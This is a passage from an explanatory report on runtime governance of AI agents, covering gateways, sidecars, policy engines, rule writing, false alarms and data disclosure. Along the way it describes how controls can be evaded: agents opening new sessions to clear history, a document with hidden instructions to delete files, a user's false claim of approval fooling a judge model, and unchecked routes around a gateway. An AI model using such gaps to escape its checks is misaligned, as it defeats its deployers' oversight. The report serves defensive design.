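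Each sidecar sends requests covered by clear rules, such as tool permissions and rate limits, to a fast deterministic engine, and requests whose acceptability depends on purpose or context to a slower engine that interprets them. Because the sidecar runs outside the agent's software, it can work with agents whose internals the deployer can't inspect.

Tran and colleagues present a reference design but report no tests of it. They concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the interpreting engine approves something it should refuse. The design also gives the deployer no control over what an outside service does with data it has already received.

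Rules that depend on a count across agents are harder to evaluate locally. Forrester gives the example of a company that allows one message per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, write to the same customer on the same day, so the customer gets five messages even though each agent has kept to its own limit. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on fast checks for governed agents, also warns that copying a local database can't enforce a shared quota.

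*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise in which sidecars apply local rules, such as removing personal data, and forward calls to a central gateway, which enforces budgets and other rules that span agents. The retailer could check its approved list locally and enforce the daily message limit at the gateway. That would save little time on emails, since the gateway would still have to count each one, but internal database lookups could skip the gateway.

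### Checks inside the agent

Checks inside the agent are easy to set up, and they can improve the agent's work as well as restrict it. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe the policy system they built into IBM's open-source agent CUGA. It can intervene at five points: it can stop a request before planning begins, add step-by-step instructions to the prompt, add advice to the descriptions of tools, pause a risky call until a person approves it, and reformat the final answer.

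In tests, the system raised the success rate of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 100% on 27 insurance customer-care tasks and from 49.2% to 82.3% on 26 back-office tasks. Two other models also improved on both sets, and gains across the three models ranged from 15 to almost 38 percentage points.

These gains are large, but most of them don't show how well blocking works. Some came from warning the agent about unreliable tools, and others from telling it which data to use for a count. The clearest gain from a restriction came from a rule that made the agent decline questions it couldn't answer. The test sets were small, and the tests measured completed tasks rather than prevented violations. A deployer could reasonably keep this kind of guidance inside the agent and enforce strict limits elsewhere.

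Microsoft's free Agent Governance Toolkit is a prominent product of this type. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit attaches to the extension points of existing frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Microsoft claims evaluating a rule takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The company says it hopes to move the project to a foundation so no single vendor controls it.

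Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is more useful to a buyer than the launch post. The toolkit is a library rather than a managed service, and its core works without a cloud connection. If a developer installs it without loading any rules, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as governed. A strict mode blocks any action that no rule permits. The toolkit also checks each action separately, so an agent with access to a customer database and a public chat channel could read the database and then post its contents to the channel.

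Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that teams using Microsoft's Azure cloud can also run the toolkit outside the agent's process, as a sidecar.

### A service the deployer hosts

A deployer that runs its own checker can cover agents from many makers and keep the details of their actions on its own systems. It can build the checker from existing software. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* names agentgateway, an open-source Linux Foundation project, as one possible gateway, with Open Policy Agent or Cedar making the decisions.

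Hosting the gateway doesn't force agents to use it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a way to require its use for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent connects to the gateway as if it were the tool, and the real tools accept connections only from the gateway. If the retailer's email tool worked this way, it would reject a direct request from the support agent. Only the address the agent connects to would need to change in its code.

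Oswal and Cadeddu's system takes more work to set up on the agent's side. The sidecar that obtains each agent's credentials requires an extra container, a shared storage volume, a registration entry and a change to how the agent is deployed. Oswal and Cadeddu call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

Most of the several-fold increase in code that they report comes with the first agent, so a retailer with only one agent would need nearly all of that extra code to enforce a single email rule. Their company sells such a system, which makes their account of its drawbacks more persuasive than their case for its benefits. Under the conditions they set out, in-process checks are enough for an agent that only sorts complaints into five categories.

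Some experimental evidence supports putting a boundary outside the agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) tested one on simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow, using four models. The share of tasks that agents completed both safely and usefully rose by 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 35.2.

Millstone works for Redpanda, a vendor with an interest in the result. The comparison agents also had only instructions in their prompts, so the result supports adding an enforced boundary but can't show that enforcing the same rules outside the agent works better than enforcing them inside it.

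### Controls built into a platform

A company that already runs its agents on a large cloud may find it easiest to use the platform's own controls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such product on 3 March 2026. A gateway intercepts agents' requests to tools and checks them against central rules, which security and compliance staff can edit themselves.

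AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the vendor's argument that a single checkpoint outside agents and tools is easier to audit than checks scattered through them. Once a deployer attaches a set of rules, AgentCore's gateway refuses everything that no rule permits. It also leaves tools that the rules would always refuse off the agent's list, so the model doesn't waste time proposing them. These controls apply only to traffic that the deployer routes through the gateway.

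Forrester also considers the big cloud companies best placed to control agents through identity and permissions, because they already run identity systems at the scale of large enterprises and smaller vendors can't match that integration.

Surapani and colleagues rated one such system, Amazon Bedrock Agents, against their own list of requirements. Every call passes through a permission check, and the platform can attribute each call to the agent's role. But the permissions don't identify the person the agent is acting for, and nothing limits how much information the agent accumulates over many calls. Their rating covers the platform's general permission system. The newer AgentCore rules can also check a call's arguments, such as the size of a refund, so a buyer should check which product a rating describes.

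A platform can also govern agents it didn't supply. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes Unity Gateway, which routes requests to models and tools from several companies and can govern outside coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The gateway is generally available, but the policies that check the content of requests and responses are still in beta, and an administrator has to switch them on. The retailer could therefore control access to its tools with a finished product, but would need a beta feature to check the content of the emails.

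### An independent provider

An independent provider can specialise in rules that the retailer's own staff would struggle to write, and it has no agent or model of its own to protect, though it could still have a conflict of interest depending on who pays it. Gillin (2026), in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*, reports on one such service, from the startup ZeroDrift.

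The customer's software sends each outgoing message to ZeroDrift's service, which returns any violations and their severity. The service can also supply a corrected version, recommend blocking the message or refer it to a person. ZeroDrift says its model finds rules in a company's written policies and that lawyers labelled its training data. Customers choose which rules to enforce and can turn them on or off while their applications are running.

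ZeroDrift charges one cent per check, so 10,000 emails a month would cost the retailer $100, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. But the service examines only outgoing messages, so it wouldn't stop the agent from issuing an improper refund. The retailer's software also has to send each message for checking and act on the answer, so the retailer still has to build the enforcement point even though the provider runs the decision point.

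Buying from an independent company doesn't necessarily move the check outside the agent either. Credo AI's *Agent Governor* describes a product that enforces rules within the agent's harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Credo AI says the product isn't tied to a single vendor, but for now it supports only Claude Code. It is a research preview with no service guarantee for production use. Its ready-made policies draw on sources such as the EU's AI Act, which could save a compliance team a lot of work. But customers can't yet create their own policies, so the retailer couldn't add its list of repair firms.

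There are many other vendors. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a November market review, covers 46 vendor families and offers. Forrester believes no single vendor covers everything and advises companies to combine controls now instead of waiting for a complete product.

The table compares the four arrangements by their designs, since the tests described above don't compare them with one another.

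| | Inside the agent | Hosted by the deployer | Built into a platform | Independent provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage across vendors | Usually one framework at a time | Any agent whose tools sit behind the gateway | Traffic routed through the platform, sometimes from other makers' agents | Depends on the product, and can be narrow |
| Independence from the agent's builders | Weak when one team edits both | Good when a separate team runs it | Weaker when the platform also supplies the agent or model | Potentially the strongest |
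| Cost | Lowest for a first agent | Staff time to build and run it | Low for existing customers | Fees plus integration work |
| Speed of rule updates | May require updating each agent | One central edit | One central edit | Fast, within what the provider lets customers change |
| Expertise | The agent's developers | The deployer's own staff | Strong on access and security | Strong on specialised rules |

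A deployer can combine options from different columns. For example, the retailer could use its cloud provider's gateway for the approved list and pay an independent company to check the wording of emails. Writing the rules in an open format would make this arrangement easier to change later.

### The coverage problem

All four arrangements fail if an agent acts without being checked. The simplest case is an agent that nobody has connected to the service. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that anyone who can call a programming interface can create an agent, and that identity checks, rules and records all depend on the agent presenting itself. For example, an employee in the returns department might build an agent over a weekend and give it a staff member's password.

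They suggest finding such agents by checking for mismatches between code, deployment records, issued credentials and other sources. A running program that holds a credential but appears in none of the company's code deserves urgent attention. Their scanner for finding agents is a tested library, but their running system doesn't use it yet.

Unknown agents seem to be common, but the figures come from surveys that vendors paid for. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, in which 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports a higher figure from another survey. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published that survey, states that the vendor Token Security commissioned it.

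Agents bought from other companies pose a different problem. Forrester notes that the buyer may get only a description of the agent's limits and claims about its behaviour, with no access to its code, prompts, plans or individual actions. If the retailer hires a booking agent that runs on a supplier's servers, it may get only logs after the event. It can still control which of its own systems the agent may enter, but it can't check an email that the agent sends from the supplier's mail server.

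An agent that can run code may also act outside the checked route. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a gateway can enforce rules only on the calls it can observe, which excludes actions inside a separate code-execution environment. The deployer therefore has to restrict what that environment can reach, as well as check the agent's ordinary tool calls.

These gaps make a provider's coverage figures easy to misread. A service may truthfully report that it checked every request it received, even if half the company's emails never reached it. *ZeroGate* argues that a claim about enforcement coverage must leave out any route that the gate doesn't control. Retries, background jobs and alternative credentials are all routes that need a check.

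Many deployers will want to start by having the service record its decisions without blocking anything. *ZeroGate* supports this as a way to find missing connections and mistakes in how the service interprets actions. But good results in this mode don't show that the service can block an action. Before relying on the service, the retailer should list every way an email can leave the company and try to send a forbidden test message by each one.

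### How many organisations enforce rules automatically

Surveys suggest that only a minority of companies enforce agent policies automatically. In the largest survey, the consulting firm Deloitte questioned 3,235 people in August and September 2025. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* reports that 21% of them said their company had a mature model for governing agents. The survey is more than a year old, and respondents were judging their own companies.

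In a 2026 survey of nearly 500 organisations by McKinsey, another consulting firm, about a third said they were taking steps to develop the necessary practices, including controls on agents, according to TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*. Both firms advise companies on AI, so they have some stake in the findings, but neither survey advertised a particular checking product.

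For *The governance gap*, the investment firm Georgian asked technical decision-makers which safeguards they used. Human approval was the most common, at 75%, and policy-as-code was the least common, at 29%. The 29% figure is probably the most relevant for a deployer, although a company can use policy-as-code on its own servers without an outside service.

The vendors' numbers vary much more. Netskope (2026) reports that governance enforcing policy in real time has reached only 7%. The Cequence survey found that 34.2% check whether an agent has authority at the moment it acts, and the Token Security survey found that 11% automatically block actions outside an agent's scope. The questions differ too much for an average to be meaningful. None of these figures measures how many organisations use an outside governance provider, so a buyer can't tell from them whether such services are standard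 practice or rare.

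## Writing rules the service can enforce

Companies write most of their policies for people, who use judgement to fill the gaps. To have a service enforce those policies, a deployer has to turn each sentence into a condition a program can test or an instruction for a judge model. Fixed conditions can probably cover most of the rules for an agent with a narrow job, like the retailer's. Rules about sequences of actions are harder because the checker has to keep a record of earlier steps, and some rules about several agents need a record that spans all of them.

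### From a sentence to a condition

No program can test the retailer's rule "Share no more than the repair requires" as it stands, because nobody has defined what a repair requires and the agent writes its emails in free text.

The retailer's staff first have to decide what the rule means. They might agree that a repair firm needs the customer's name, address and phone number, the model of the machine and a description of the fault. The firm doesn't need payment details, past orders or notes on earlier complaints.

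An engineer can then replace the general email tool with a "request repair" tool that has one field for each permitted item, plus the case number and the name of the firm. The service can use these fields to enforce an exact condition: the request may go out only if the firm is on the approved list, the case belongs to the customer the agent is serving, and the contact details match that customer's record. This also stops an agent from sending the wrong customer's details to an approved firm, which the approved list alone would not prevent.

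Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on an airline agent in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. The tool for cancelling a ticket originally took only the ticket number. They added the user's identity as an input, so a program could check that the ticket belonged to that user.

The fault description is still free text, so the agent could mention in it that the customer is going through a divorce. A pattern can catch a card number in that field, but it takes a person or a judge model to catch a mention of the divorce. The vague part of the rule now covers one field instead of a whole email.

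Rules for a judge model need similar precision. Google Cloud advises customers to replace a "reasonable" running time for a server with a limit such as 72 hours. It also criticises the rule "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours". "Give money back" doesn't match any field name in the refund tool, anger is subjective, and business hours are ambiguous without a time zone.

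Software can help draft rules. In an example from AWS, its service converts a sentence that lets a refund agent process refunds of less than $500 into a rule in the Cedar language. The service also checks whether a draft is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Someone should still read the rule, because it can match the sentence exactly but miss its purpose. The refund rule, for example, would allow ten refunds of $499 to the same customer.

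### Violations spread over several steps

Each of those ten refunds passes the check, but together they total $4,990. Data can leak in a similar way when an agent reads a restricted file and then emails its contents outside, which is the gap in Microsoft's toolkit. A checker that evaluates one action at a time has to either forbid one of those two steps altogether or allow both.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests four violations of this kind:

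- issuing a refund before checking the refund policy
- changing a file after a money-laundering check
- making a third transfer when the limit is two
- sending a message after reading untrusted content, without asking for confirmation again

A checker with no memory missed all four violations, while one that tracked the sequence of steps caught all four and raised no false alarm on a compliant example. Because the researchers built the examples so that each step was legitimate on its own, the result shows which rules a checker needs memory to enforce, but not how often agents break them.

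Commercial products now offer such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action happens or cap a running total. In one example, an agent may sell shares only if someone has, within the past hour, approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. AWS wrote a new language for these rules, Dogwood, which extends Cedar.

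A rule can look back at most 24 hours, though, and only within one session, which is a group of requests that share an identifier. The caller supplies the identifier, so an agent that can choose its own could clear its history by starting a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns against relying on these rules to stop a determined caller. The retailer should use trusted software to assign the identifiers and keep any strict daily limit in a separate system.

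Simultaneous requests can also defeat a rule that looks correct. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third. InfoQ also reports that Cedar's automated analysis tools don't work on rules about sequences, so deployers can't use them to find mistakes in these rules, which are the hardest to write.

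Another problem, which *Tether* (2026) points out, is that Dogwood keeps no label showing where a file's contents came from. If the agent copies a restricted file under a new name and emails the copy, a rule about the original file won't apply unless the rule's author has spelled out each kind of copying step. The retailer could use a blunter rule, such as blocking outside email for the rest of the session once the agent has read anything restricted. That would stop some harmless emails but would be much harder to evade.

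### Scoring an action by its history

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy give these rules a general mathematical form. Each rule $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose and owner, and $P_i$ is its execution path after $i$ steps. The proposed next action is $s^*$, and $\Sigma$ is the state shared across agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule.

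An ordinary permission depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule that a person must approve every outside email also depends on the path. The checker can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether anyone has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

The engine combines the rules into one score for the proposed action:

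$$v_i = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Suppose one rule returns 0.4 and another returns 0.1. The chance that the action breaks neither is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the combined score is 0.46. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the engine allows the action, pauses the task for a hint or a human decision, or blocks the action and ends the task.

The multiplication is correct only if the rules are independent. Two rules that both react to a home address in the same email would count one problem twice. Small scores also add up quickly. Twenty independent rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of rules could block an action that no single rule would block, and that the tools to manage this don't exist yet.

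They also propose a *risk budget*, $B$. The organisation tries to get the most useful work from its agents while keeping the sum of the tasks' expected final scores at or below $B$. With a budget of 0.1, ten tasks could each finish with a score of 0.01. The goal has to include useful work because an engine that blocked everything would meet any budget.

The budget as they define it counts only the score of a task's last step, so it can miss risk from earlier steps. Their rule against data leaks scores only actions that send data out. Suppose the support agent sends an email that scores 0.3, the engine allows it, and the agent then closes the ticket, which scores zero. The task adds nothing to the total, although the risky email has gone out. Using the highest score on the path instead would be a simple improvement.

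The scores would also have to be calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of the actions scoring 0.7 turned out to be violations. No one yet has the labelled records to establish this. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which develops agent governance software, and its own product treats the scores as severity ratings. Since the paper is purely conceptual, a deployer has little reason to adopt the risk budget now. But most of the rules Kaptein and Khan have in mind have yes-or-no answers, and a deployer can use those without calibration.

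The framework also exposes a gap in the 2025 GaaS proposal. Kaptein and colleagues consider that design the closest to their own but say it seems to focus on the content of single actions, such as hate speech, rather than harmful sequences. This criticism is mostly fair, although one of the trading rules counts trades over a day and the trust factor carries past violations forward. An agent that reads a restricted file with permission hasn't broken a rule, so its trust factor stays the same and a later email gets no extra scrutiny.

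### Breaches that span several agents

Information barriers provide the strongest technical argument for a central service. A bank has to keep staff who advise on takeovers apart from staff who trade shares, and Kaptein and colleagues apply this rule to an advisory agent and a trading agent.

Suppose a research agent works for both an advisory agent and a trading agent. The advisory agent reads a confidential file about a takeover and asks the research agent to analyse the target company. The trading agent later asks the research agent which companies look interesting, gets the target's name and proposes to buy its shares. Someone checking only one agent's record would find no breach, because the advisory agent was allowed to read the file, the research agent answered two requests, and the trading agent acted on the research agent's suggestion.

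A shared ledger can reveal it. When the advisory agent opens the file, the service marks that agent as holding takeover information. The mark passes to the research agent with the first request and to the trading agent with the answer. The service then blocks the purchase. (If one agent reads files from both sides of the barrier, its own record is enough.)

It is hard to decide when a mark on sensitive data should carry over to a later message. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) records sensitive values as tools return them and searches for those values in later messages, including messages from other agents. It can recognise a phone number from an address book in another agent's email without relying on either agent to report where the number came from. But it might miss a message that hints at sensitive information without repeating a recorded value, such as a suggestion to buy before Thursday.

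*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead builds a graph of which events led to which, and gives the rule engine every event that led, directly or indirectly, to a proposed action. This should catch the hint, provided the graph includes every message. It could also block a lot of harmless work, since after a busy morning nearly everything the research agent does may trace back to some confidential file.

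Kyvvu's shared state takes a moment to update, and the company's researchers concede that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once. Making every agent wait for the latest state would prevent this but slow the agents down.

This argument supports one ledger for the bank, which the bank could run itself. It doesn't extend easily to a provider that serves many banks, because a breach of one bank's barrier involves only that bank's agents, and another bank's history adds nothing. InfoQ notes that anyone running rules like Dogwood's must keep each tenant's history away from every other tenant, which rules out pooling the histories.

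Serving several companies could help a provider when a violation involves more than one of them. For example, if the retailer's agent sends customer data to the repair firm's agent, which passes it to an advertiser, a provider that served both companies might be able to trace the data. But both companies would have to agree to share their records and decide whose rule applied. Kaptein and colleagues leave these questions of trust, liability and information sharing open.

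A commercial provider may not offer an organisation-wide memory. AWS's rules about sequences can follow a request through a chain of agents, but only within one session, account and region. If the three bank agents work in separate sessions, the information barrier fails. Anyone buying a service for this purpose therefore needs to know whether its memory covers a session, an account or the whole organisation.

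### Fixed rules and judge models

Some policies cannot be written as exact rules. Google's *semantic governance policies*, which were in preview in November 2026, let customers write such policies in plain English, and a judge model interprets the text each time it checks a proposed action. AWS's drafting tool also starts from a sentence, but it uses a language model only to write the rule, which a deterministic engine then enforces.

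Google Cloud describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes. The gateway sends the call to the judge, together with the conversation and the relevant rules. The judge checks whether the call fits what the user requested and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes it and gives the agent a reason.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent with a single rule, that unreleased results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete some draft files. No rule mentions deleting files, but the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A fixed rule could stop this only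 if someone had anticipated deletions.

A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec concedes that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends watching them for a while before enforcing them. The judge also skips responses that the model streams, or delivers piece by piece, so a deployer would have to turn streaming off for any agent it wants to govern this way.

A more serious weakness appears in one of Google Cloud's examples. A rule forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user tells the agent that a vice president has approved the campaign, and the judge allows the launch because the conversation now documents an approval. A user who lied would presumably get the same result. A fixed rule could require a record from the company's approval system, which the user can't create just by claiming to have approval.

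The best evidence on how much fixed rules can enforce comes from an April 2026 study by Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who call such rules *symbolic guardrails*. They reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent safety and security and found that 85% did not state requirements that anyone could verify. They then examined three sets with clear requirements, covering an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%.

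The researchers also ran agents with and without the checks. Both versions of each agent had the full policy in their instructions.

| Task and model | Requirements that fixed checks can enforce | Runs that broke such a requirement without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
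| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations of these requirements fell to zero by design, because the same checks blocked the violations and counted them. The completion rates, which are more informative, rose in every row, although the two airline gains could be luck. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learned from the error message what it had done wrong and tried again. A deployer should therefore include a reason with every refusal.

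The study has some limits. A language model wrote the medical requirements, and the researchers had the expertise to implement only 23 of the 34 enforceable ones. They compared fixed checks with instructions in a prompt, but not with a judge model. Today's models would probably break fewer rules than GPT-5.

Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed a memory of earlier steps or a way of tracking information, and simple checks covered the rest. None of the three tests involved a barrier between agents, so a bank would surely need more rules that rely on memory or tracking. For a retailer with one support agent, simple checks on single actions are the obvious place to start.

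Fixed checks couldn't enforce requirements about tone, made-up information or common sense. One airline rule, for example, forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a program could enforce this by waiting for the customer to reply with exactly the word "compensation". That would frustrate a customer who asked for money back in any other words, so a judge model is probably the better choice.

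The two methods work well together. *Sapien* (2026) proposes a language in which fixed rules set out the permitted sequences of actions, and a model answers only narrow questions at marked points. The retailer could write its repair rule this way, using fixed checks for the firm, the case and the contact details, and a judge model that reads only the description of the fault.

### Refusing what nobody has defined

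Whichever method it uses, a service also needs a way to handle actions that no rule mentions. Under *deny-by-default*, it refuses them. AWS follows this approach, and one active rule forbidding an action overrides any number of rules permitting it.

The refusals can show the deployer which rules are missing, as in the system Oswal and Cadeddu built. Suppose the support agent tries to book a courier to collect a broken machine, which nobody at the retailer had thought of. The staff can see from the entry for the refused booking that they need a rule.

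In this system, customers write their own list of actions, because a vendor can't predict what tools each customer will connect. It logs one entry for each type of unknown action instead of one for every attempt. A person usually stops after a refusal, but an agent may retry thousands of times and fill the log.

This method finds missing permissions but not missing prohibitions. If the retailer permits all emails to the courier company, the service won't refuse an email that contains a customer's payment details, so no entry will appear. Staff therefore need to review samples of allowed actions too. They also need time to consider each new entry, since the quickest way to clear a list of refusals is to permit everything on it.

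### How false alarms add up

At the GaaS paper's error rates, most of the retailer's blocked emails would be harmless. When violations are rarer, the harmless share can be even higher, even with a more accurate judge model. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break a rule. A judge that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless actions would block 900 violations and 9,990 harmless actions.

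The judge then correctly blocks 900 violations, lets 100 through, and makes 9,990 mistaken blocks, so only about one block in twelve is correct. Human review at two minutes per block would take 363 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. The reviewers would also get used to releasing whatever the judge had stopped.

False alarms add up as rules are added. Ten independent judge rules, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would together wrongly block 9.6% of the harmless actions, or about 95,500 a month.

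The best remedy is to give the judge fewer actions to check. Suppose only 20,000 of the million actions send anything outside the company, and all 1,000 violations are among them. A fixed rule can pick out those 20,000 and send only those to the judge. The judge still makes 900 correct blocks, but its mistaken blocks fall to 190, so more than four in five of its blocks are correct.

A deployer can also adjust how readily a check blocks. For filters that give each request a confidence score, AWS suggests recording the scores for days or weeks without blocking anything. Staff then label a sample of requests from across the range of scores and choose a cut-off. If violations are as rare as one in a thousand, a small random sample may contain none, so the retailer should add some of its own.

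### When a shared rule is wrong

A governance provider can maintain one set of rules for all its tenants, but a mistake in that set reaches all of them. For example, a shared rule might block card numbers in outgoing messages. If someone at the provider edits it to match any sixteen-digit number, it could also block a retailer's delivery emails, which contain sixteen-digit parcel tracking numbers, and another tenant's invoices. Both companies may first look for the fault in their own systems, even though neither has changed anything.

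The opposite mistake, an edit that leaves a rule matching nothing, is harder to notice. Card numbers go out from every tenant, and nobody complains because the rule blocks no messages.

AWS says an updated rule takes effect within seconds. Even a correct update can interrupt work, because adding or changing a rule about sequences ends every open session that depends on such rules, and the next request in each one fails.

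*Staged release* limits the damage a new rule can do. The provider first runs the rule on live requests without enforcing it, while the old rules stay in force. AWS counts how often the new rule would have changed a decision, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a similar report of what a policy would have blocked. The provider can then enforce the rule on its own agents, then on a few volunteer tenants, and finally on everyone.

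AWS treats a long run of zero changed decisions as a sign that a new rule won't block current traffic. But a rule that matches nothing also changes no decisions, so the provider should also test it with deliberate violations. AWS enforces a new rule immediately unless its author chooses the log-only setting. If someone has put the whole engine in log-only mode, it enforces no rules, even those marked as active.

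*Replay* can find mistakes in a rule before it is applied to live requests. AI Agent Assembly, an open-source tool, runs a file of recorded actions through a new rule and reports the verdict each would have received. The retailer could have replayed last month's delivery emails and found the problem with its tracking numbers in minutes.

For an exact replay, the record must include everything the original decision depended on. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that stores the action, the policy version and a digital fingerprint of the system's state. In one example, the system sends an email to a person for approval. Replaying that decision under the same policy and state gives the same verdict, while a stricter policy gives a denial. The example is only an illustration, and Fatmi works for the company that makes the system. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved state is the right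 one but can't recreate it, so replaying rules about sequences requires the history itself.

Replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. An agent that can't email a repair firm might give up, ask a person or look for another way to send the message. Judge models add uncertainty because they may give a different verdict on a second run. Replay is therefore good at finding actions that fixed rules would block by mistake, but weaker at predicting how agents will behave under those rules.

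Each tenant should test a shared rule on its own records, since a retailer's tracking numbers, for example, appear only in that retailer's emails. The contract should give each tenant notice of changes, time to run the test and the right to stay on the previous version if the test fails. The provider could enforce a rule against an attack already under way without waiting for these tests, as long as it tells its tenants immediately and lets each of them switch the rule off.

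## Limiting what the service can see and change

A judge model can't assess the fault description in a repair request without reading it. Sending the service more of an action helps it judge the action, but also gives an outside company more confidential material. Most of the retailer's rules depend on a small part of each email, or on a fact that its own software can work out first, so it can avoid much of this trade-off by sending only what each rule needs. It should limit what it sends before it studies the provider's security, because a breach at the provider can't expose data the provider never received.

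### What each rule needs

| Rule | What the check depends on | The least the provider could receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email only approved repair firms | The recipient's address and the approved list | A yes or no from the retailer's copy of the list |
| The case must belong to the customer the agent is serving | The case number and the customer's identity | A yes or no from the case database |
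| One message per customer per day, across all agents | The customer's identity and earlier messages | A code that stands for the customer and changes daily |
| No outside email after reading restricted data | The agent's earlier steps | A sensitivity label for what the agent has read |
| No card numbers | The full text | A yes or no from a pattern check at the retailer |
| Describe only what the repair requires | The fault description | The fault description |

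Only the last rule requires the retailer to send text. A rule can depend on an agent's history without disclosing much of it. For example, the running sensitivity level in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* doesn't include the contents of the files.

With the yes-or-no answers, the retailer's software does most of the check itself, and the provider cannot detect a mistake. If the agent's own process supplies the answer, a compromised agent could send a yes every time, so it is better to compute the answer in the gateway in front of the email tool.

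### Sending less of the email

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), a companion paper by Oswal and Cadeddu, describes a systematic way to limit what the service sees. It sorts the fields of each type of action into three tiers. Fields that a rule may need go to the service unchanged if they identify nobody, and in a reduced form if they identify someone. All other fields stay in the customer's environment.

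In their worked example, an agent emails Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary" and two attachments. The service receives the domain "customer.com", the message size and the number of attachments, which is enough to decide whether the agent may email this company. It does not receive Jane Doe's name or the subject line.

The customer's software also computes a fingerprint of the complete request before removing anything, and the service's log stores that fingerprint. Someone who has the original email can later confirm that it matches the entry, even though the log leaves out the removed details. Names should be kept out of the log because tamper-evident logs are designed to make deletion difficult, so any name in one may stay there for years.

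The fingerprint leaks a little information, because anyone with the log can test a guess against it. A short email with a standard subject line and no attachments might be guessable. Mixing in a random value that only the customer keeps would prevent this, but the paper's formula doesn't include one.

Oswal and Cadeddu classified 19 fields across five types of action. Eleven go to the service unchanged, six go in reduced form and two are never sent. The eight that are reduced or withheld (42%) include the most identifying fields, such as the recipient of an email and the payee of a payment. The fields come from the company's own reference rules, so the proportions could be quite different at other companies.

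Reduced fields can still reveal a lot. A series of domains shows whom a company deals with, and a call to a specialist medical service reveals something about the patient even without a name. A domain can also be too broad for the rule. If one of the retailer's approved repairers uses a public email service, approving that domain would also approve the service's millions of other users. The yes-or-no answer works better here, and Oswal and Cadeddu's system already uses one for payees.

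Their first attempt at shortening file paths also failed. The software replaced parts of a path that looked like identifiers, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because that name mixes words with a number. A test that searched the whole output for known sensitive values caught the mistake. They now drop the last component of every path, so nobody can write a rule about file types. They concluded that removing a whole component is safer than trying to clean it.

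Personal details are hard to remove from the retailer's fault description. Software could strip out the customer's name and phone number but leave in the remark about a divorce. If the retailer doesn't want an outside company to read such remarks, it should run the judge model on its own systems.

### Refusing actions doesn't limit disclosure

Deny-by-default limits what an agent may do, but not how much data goes to the provider. Suppose an administrator moves the subject line from the third tier to the first. From the next email on, every subject line goes to the provider and into its log. No rule has changed and the service hasn't refused anything, so nothing alerts the retailer. No rule in Oswal and Cadeddu's reference set uses the subject line, so the retailer would gain nothing from the extra disclosure.

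The risk grows when the provider's server supplies the list of tiers while agents are running, because one edit in a console can then change what every agent discloses. Previously, changing the list required a new software release, which the customer could review.

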